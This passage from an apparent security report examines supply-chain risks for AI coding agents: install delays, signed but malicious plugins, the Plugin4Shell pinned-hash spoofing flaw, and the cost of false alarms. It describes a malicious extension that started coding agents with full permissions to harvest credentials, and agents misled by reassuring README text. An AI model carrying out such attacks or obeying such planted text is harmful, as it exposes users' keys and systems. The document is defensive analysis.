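The main drawback of a delay is that it also holds back security fixes. If a new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, a one-week delay leaves the program exposed for another week. A delay can also conflict with the hook. If a package's only safe version is two days old, the hook would reject every older version as vulnerable and the delay would reject the new one, so the agent could not install the package at all. One solution is to let releases through early if a trusted vulnerability database lists them as a fix. Attackers would then have to get a false entry into the database to use this exception.

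Waiting a week to install an ordinary release usually does little harm. Agents in the *YUL* tests often chose outdated versions from memory, so the wait would not have affected many of their installations.

### Valid signatures on malicious code

Agents in Shan's audit never checked a signature. Checking signatures would catch some forgeries, but a valid signature shows only that someone with the right key or account approved the file, not that the code is safe.

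The Config Pig, a security blog, describes a case in which the publishers were dishonest. In June 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, disclosed that 15 plugins in its official marketplace were stealing keys for AI services. The plugins were signed, came from verified vendors and had almost 70,000 installations. They offered chat and code review, and seemed to do both well. When a developer saved an AI provider's key in the settings, the plugin sent it to an outside server. Checking the signature would have correctly confirmed that the plugin came from its vendor, but would not have revealed the theft.

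Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's account. Pillar Security reports that an automated attacker broke into the build system of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, and stole credentials for publishing extensions. The attacker used them to publish a malicious VS Code extension that started any coding agents on the developer's machine with all permissions enabled and told them to collect passwords and access keys. Pillar Security doesn't say whether the extension was signed, but if a marketplace signs whatever an account uploads, an attacker with stolen credentials can get a valid signature.

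A build attestation can be accurate and still unhelpful for the same reason. Bagmar and Saraf describe how attackers used a pull request, presented as a documentation change, to make the build system of Ultralytics, an image-recognition project, release software containing a cryptocurrency miner. An attestation that the project's own build system produced that release would have been correct.

Despite these attacks, a signature still exposes a file that a stranger has altered or published under a false identity, provided the user gets the correct public key from a source the attacker doesn't control. Provenance is therefore one reason to trust a file, but it doesn't justify an agent skipping the other checks or running the code with access to passwords.

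### Plugin4Shell

Software that is supposed to verify can also fail to. Coding agents accept plugins, which add commands and tools. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions, so a malicious plugin can do whatever the user can.

To protect users, a marketplace can review a plugin once and pin it to the reviewed version. It records that version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one state of the code in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. If an attacker later changes the plugin, the changed code will have a different hash, so the agent should keep installing the reviewed code.

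In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to confirm that they had received the pinned version. Constantin (2026), in a news article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, explains that some services allow a Git branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch.

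An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore create a branch named after the approved hash, put malicious code in it and make it the repository's default. The agent would request the approved version, receive the attacker's code and report that it had installed the approved version. The user would not have to click anything. Gemini CLI failed slightly differently, because it fetched the right code and then switched to a branch with a misleading name.

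The fix takes one line of code, which compares the hash of the installed files with the pinned hash and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

AIR sells products that protect against this attack, so it has an interest in making the flaw seem serious. Its claim that millions of agents were affected counts people who used the vulnerable software, not victims. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, which would block the attack on three of the four agents for plugins hosted on GitHub. But repository takeovers are realistic, as AIR says 925 skills, a similar kind of add-on, were taken over this way, affecting 134,000 agents.

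The agents already had the correct hash and used it to request the code, but they never checked the code they received against it. A better prompt could not reliably have fixed this, since the harness reported that the installation had succeeded. Harness developers need to test their checks with deliberately wrong files, because when all the files are genuine, a check that never rejects anything looks the same as a working one.

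### Counting the cost of false alarms

A pre-install check is worth running if its cost, including the time people spend on false alarms, is less than the loss it prevents. The earlier inequality for checks by hand needs one more term:

c + f × r < q × d × L

Here *f* is the share of installations that set off a false alarm, and *r* is the time needed to resolve one. As before, *c* is the cost of the check, *q* the chance of harm, *d* the share caught and *L* the loss.

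Suppose the hook takes two seconds, 0.5% of installations set off a false alarm, and a person needs five minutes to resolve each one. The hook then adds an average of 2 + 0.005 × 300 = 3.5 seconds per installation. If a compromised laptop takes up 40 hours of work and the hook catches every harmful package, the hook saves time overall when more than about one installation in 41,000 is harmful. If it catches only half of them, the threshold rises to about one in 20,600.

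The result is much less favourable for a project that uses PyTorch's registry, because the hook would raise an alarm on every installation. It would then add about 302 seconds per installation, and would save time overall only if more than one installation in 477 were harmful. Adding that registry to the trusted list would solve the problem, but somebody has to decide which registries to trust. If users can add one with a single click, they may approve an attacker's registry as readily as they approve commands.

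The agent could deal with many false alarms itself. If the hook flags `tomli`, the agent can look up the package and confirm that the project needs it in seconds, without involving the user. But it could also dismiss a correct alarm, especially if the README contains a reassuring explanation. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, such explanations accompanied 36 of the 91 installations of packages with misspelled or confusingly similar names. It would be safer to have the agent gather the evidence and leave the decision to override the hook to a fixed rule or the user.
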